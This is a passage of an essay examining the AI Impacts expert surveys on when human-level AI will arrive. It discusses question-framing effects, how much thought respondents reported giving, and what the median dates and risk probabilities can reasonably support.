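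Paul Slovic reviews similar findings about preferences in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). Offered a good chance of a small prize and a small chance of a large one, many people choose the first but set a higher price on the second. A price is an amount of money, so naming one draws attention to the size of the prize. This is the closest parallel to the HLMI result, since asking for a different kind of answer is enough to change the judgment. Giving years may likewise draw attention to the pace of progress, and giving probabilities may draw attention to the ways it could fail, though nobody has tested this.

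The view that people construct their answers when asked fits the ESPAI findings better than the alternatives do. It accounts for the effect of the answer format, the effect of thinking about particular jobs, the many answers of exactly five or ten years, and the forecast that AI would master poker three years after it had. Zaller and Feldman's version is also compatible with the evidence that the answers reflect some knowledge, because researchers who have noticed ChatGPT will think of it when they answer and give earlier dates.

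Constructing answers differs only slightly from having divided beliefs, but the difference matters for how to use the numbers. A researcher with divided beliefs has two probabilities, and each guides her in some part of her life. If she instead constructs her answers, she has only the considerations she uses to produce a number, and that number may never influence anything she does after the questionnaire.

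### How much had they thought about it?

Respondents' reports of how much they had thought about the subject give some idea of how many had a settled view. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something similar would be developed. In a companion question, 10.3% said the same about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

According to AI Impacts, the answer options for that companion question ran from "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", to "a great deal". The second-highest option was "a lot", with the example "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". In Grace and colleagues' figures, 1,113 people (about 40% of all respondents) chose one of the top two options. Most of the others chose an option below the one that mentions having their own views. Nobody has published the full breakdown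 for timing, but the smaller share at the top of the scale suggests that respondents had thought about timing no more than about social impacts.

Grace uses these figures to show that people with a special interest in AI risk don't dominate the sample, and they support that point well. But having few such people in the sample also means that few respondents have studied the question. The typical respondent finished the survey in about 16 minutes and gave six or seven dated forecasts among other answers, which leaves at most two and a half minutes for each forecast.

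The typical respondent may still have had a credence. People have opinions about tomorrow's weather without having thought about it much, and a researcher who uses AI systems every day may have absorbed a sense of their progress. The labels were also only examples. But the reports do rule out the idea that most of these dates summarise a worked-out view.

When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, 44% of respondents said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Among people given fixed years, the median chance of HLMI within 20 years was 30%, yet about 30% of them put it at roughly 4% or lower, or at 75% or higher. Grace remarks of the 2022 answers that almost every combination of date and probability has a supporter. Many researchers evidently don't know how unusual their number is. They may never have compared answers, but people who regularly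 used such a probability in their work would probably have found out.

If the constructed-answer reading is right, people who have thought a lot about timing should be less affected by whether a question asks for years or probabilities. The published data could test this. If the gap between the two kinds of answers is as large among these people as among everyone else, lack of thought isn't the cause.

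### Rough guesses and the case for ignoring them

In the AI Impacts *FAQ*, Grace calls the forecasts rough estimates and says that the right response is often urgent, more careful analysis rather than action based on the exact numbers. She gives two reasons for collecting them anyway.

One of her reasons is that the answers correct a false belief. People often assumed that nobody who worked in AI worried about an existential risk from it, which would have been a strong reason for the public to relax. Even uncertain answers from thousands of researchers disprove that assumption. Her other reason is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides whether to speed up a technology or regulate it is relying on a guess about the future, and she thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guesses of whoever makes the decision.

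The alternatives give her some support. Grace and colleagues list median dates for the arrival of transformative or human-level AI, taken from models that the research organisation Epoch AI reviewed in 2023. A model based on the computation that brains use gives 2052, one based on simulating a whole brain gives 2064, and one based on the rate of new insights gives a date after 3000. Explicit models avoid contradictions between answers, but their results depend just as much on choices that nobody can check.

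Grace and colleagues also point out that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. But averaging only removes errors that differ from person to person, so the shared effect of the answer format remains.

A sceptic can go further and say that these dates shouldn't enter a forecast at all. What counts is how much the answers depend on the truth. Let E stand for the survey's result. A reader who wants to use it to estimate the chance of HLMI by 2047 should multiply her odds by

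P(E, given HLMI by 2047) / P(E, given no HLMI by 2047).

Suppose she starts with a 40% probability that HLMI arrives by 2047. If the survey result is one and a half times as likely in a world where that happens as in one where it doesn't, she should move to 50%. If researchers would have said much the same in either world, the ratio of those likelihoods is 1 and she should stay at 40%. The sceptic concludes that the ratio is close to 1 because respondents haven't seen past HLMI forecasts come true or fail, they are experts in building AI and not in forecasting, and changing the form of the question moves their dates further than a year of remarkable progress did.

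This argument is persuasive about the exact year, but it goes too far if it means the answers contain no information. The 2016 respondents had some idea of which tasks AI would master sooner, and the HLMI dates moved in a sensible direction after ChatGPT. How much a reader should learn from the answers depends on what she already knows. If she follows AI closely, she has seen the same systems as the respondents and would be counting the same evidence twice by also relying on their answers. But a reader who thought human-level AI was science fiction has good reason to reconsider, which is Grace's first argument.

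### What the answers can support

A single median year would summarize researchers' beliefs only if their answers were probabilities they held, with errors that cancel out. The HLMI answers don't meet that condition. It is fair to report 2047 as the result of a particular mixture of answer formats, but not as a date researchers believe in.

If respondents have imprecise credences, a range across wordings is a better summary. For HLMI in 2023, the range runs from 2040 to 2057, or to 2116 if FAOL is the same event. It isn't a confidence interval, because nobody chose the wordings at random from all the reasonable ones, and another wording could give a date outside the range. If respondents instead have divided beliefs, each date should be reported with its question. An employer who wants to know when machines can complete well-defined assignments would then need a different date from a government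 planning for the end of human labor.

Comparisons over time remain valid under nearly every interpretation of the answers, provided the question wording stays the same. A constant bias cancels out, as the equal 12-year falls between 2022 and 2023 suggest. Even if people construct their answers when asked, a fall shows that what comes to researchers' minds about AI has changed. The direction of the change is more reliable than its size, and Portfolio reports a further move in the same direction, to 2042, in the 2024 wave.

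If most answers are constructed, the level of the forecasts supports only the weaker finding that researchers don't rule an outcome out. This finding depends much less on wording. In the 2023 forecasts, according to Grace and colleagues, the average probability reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at 50%. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, and 26% gave at least 25%, although they could have entered zero.

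For FAOL, the claim can only be about researchers as a group, because an average can reach 10% when a minority gives high probabilities and others answer zero. For HLMI, it also holds for most individuals, since about 85% of the people asked about fixed years gave HLMI at least a 4% chance of arriving within 20 years.
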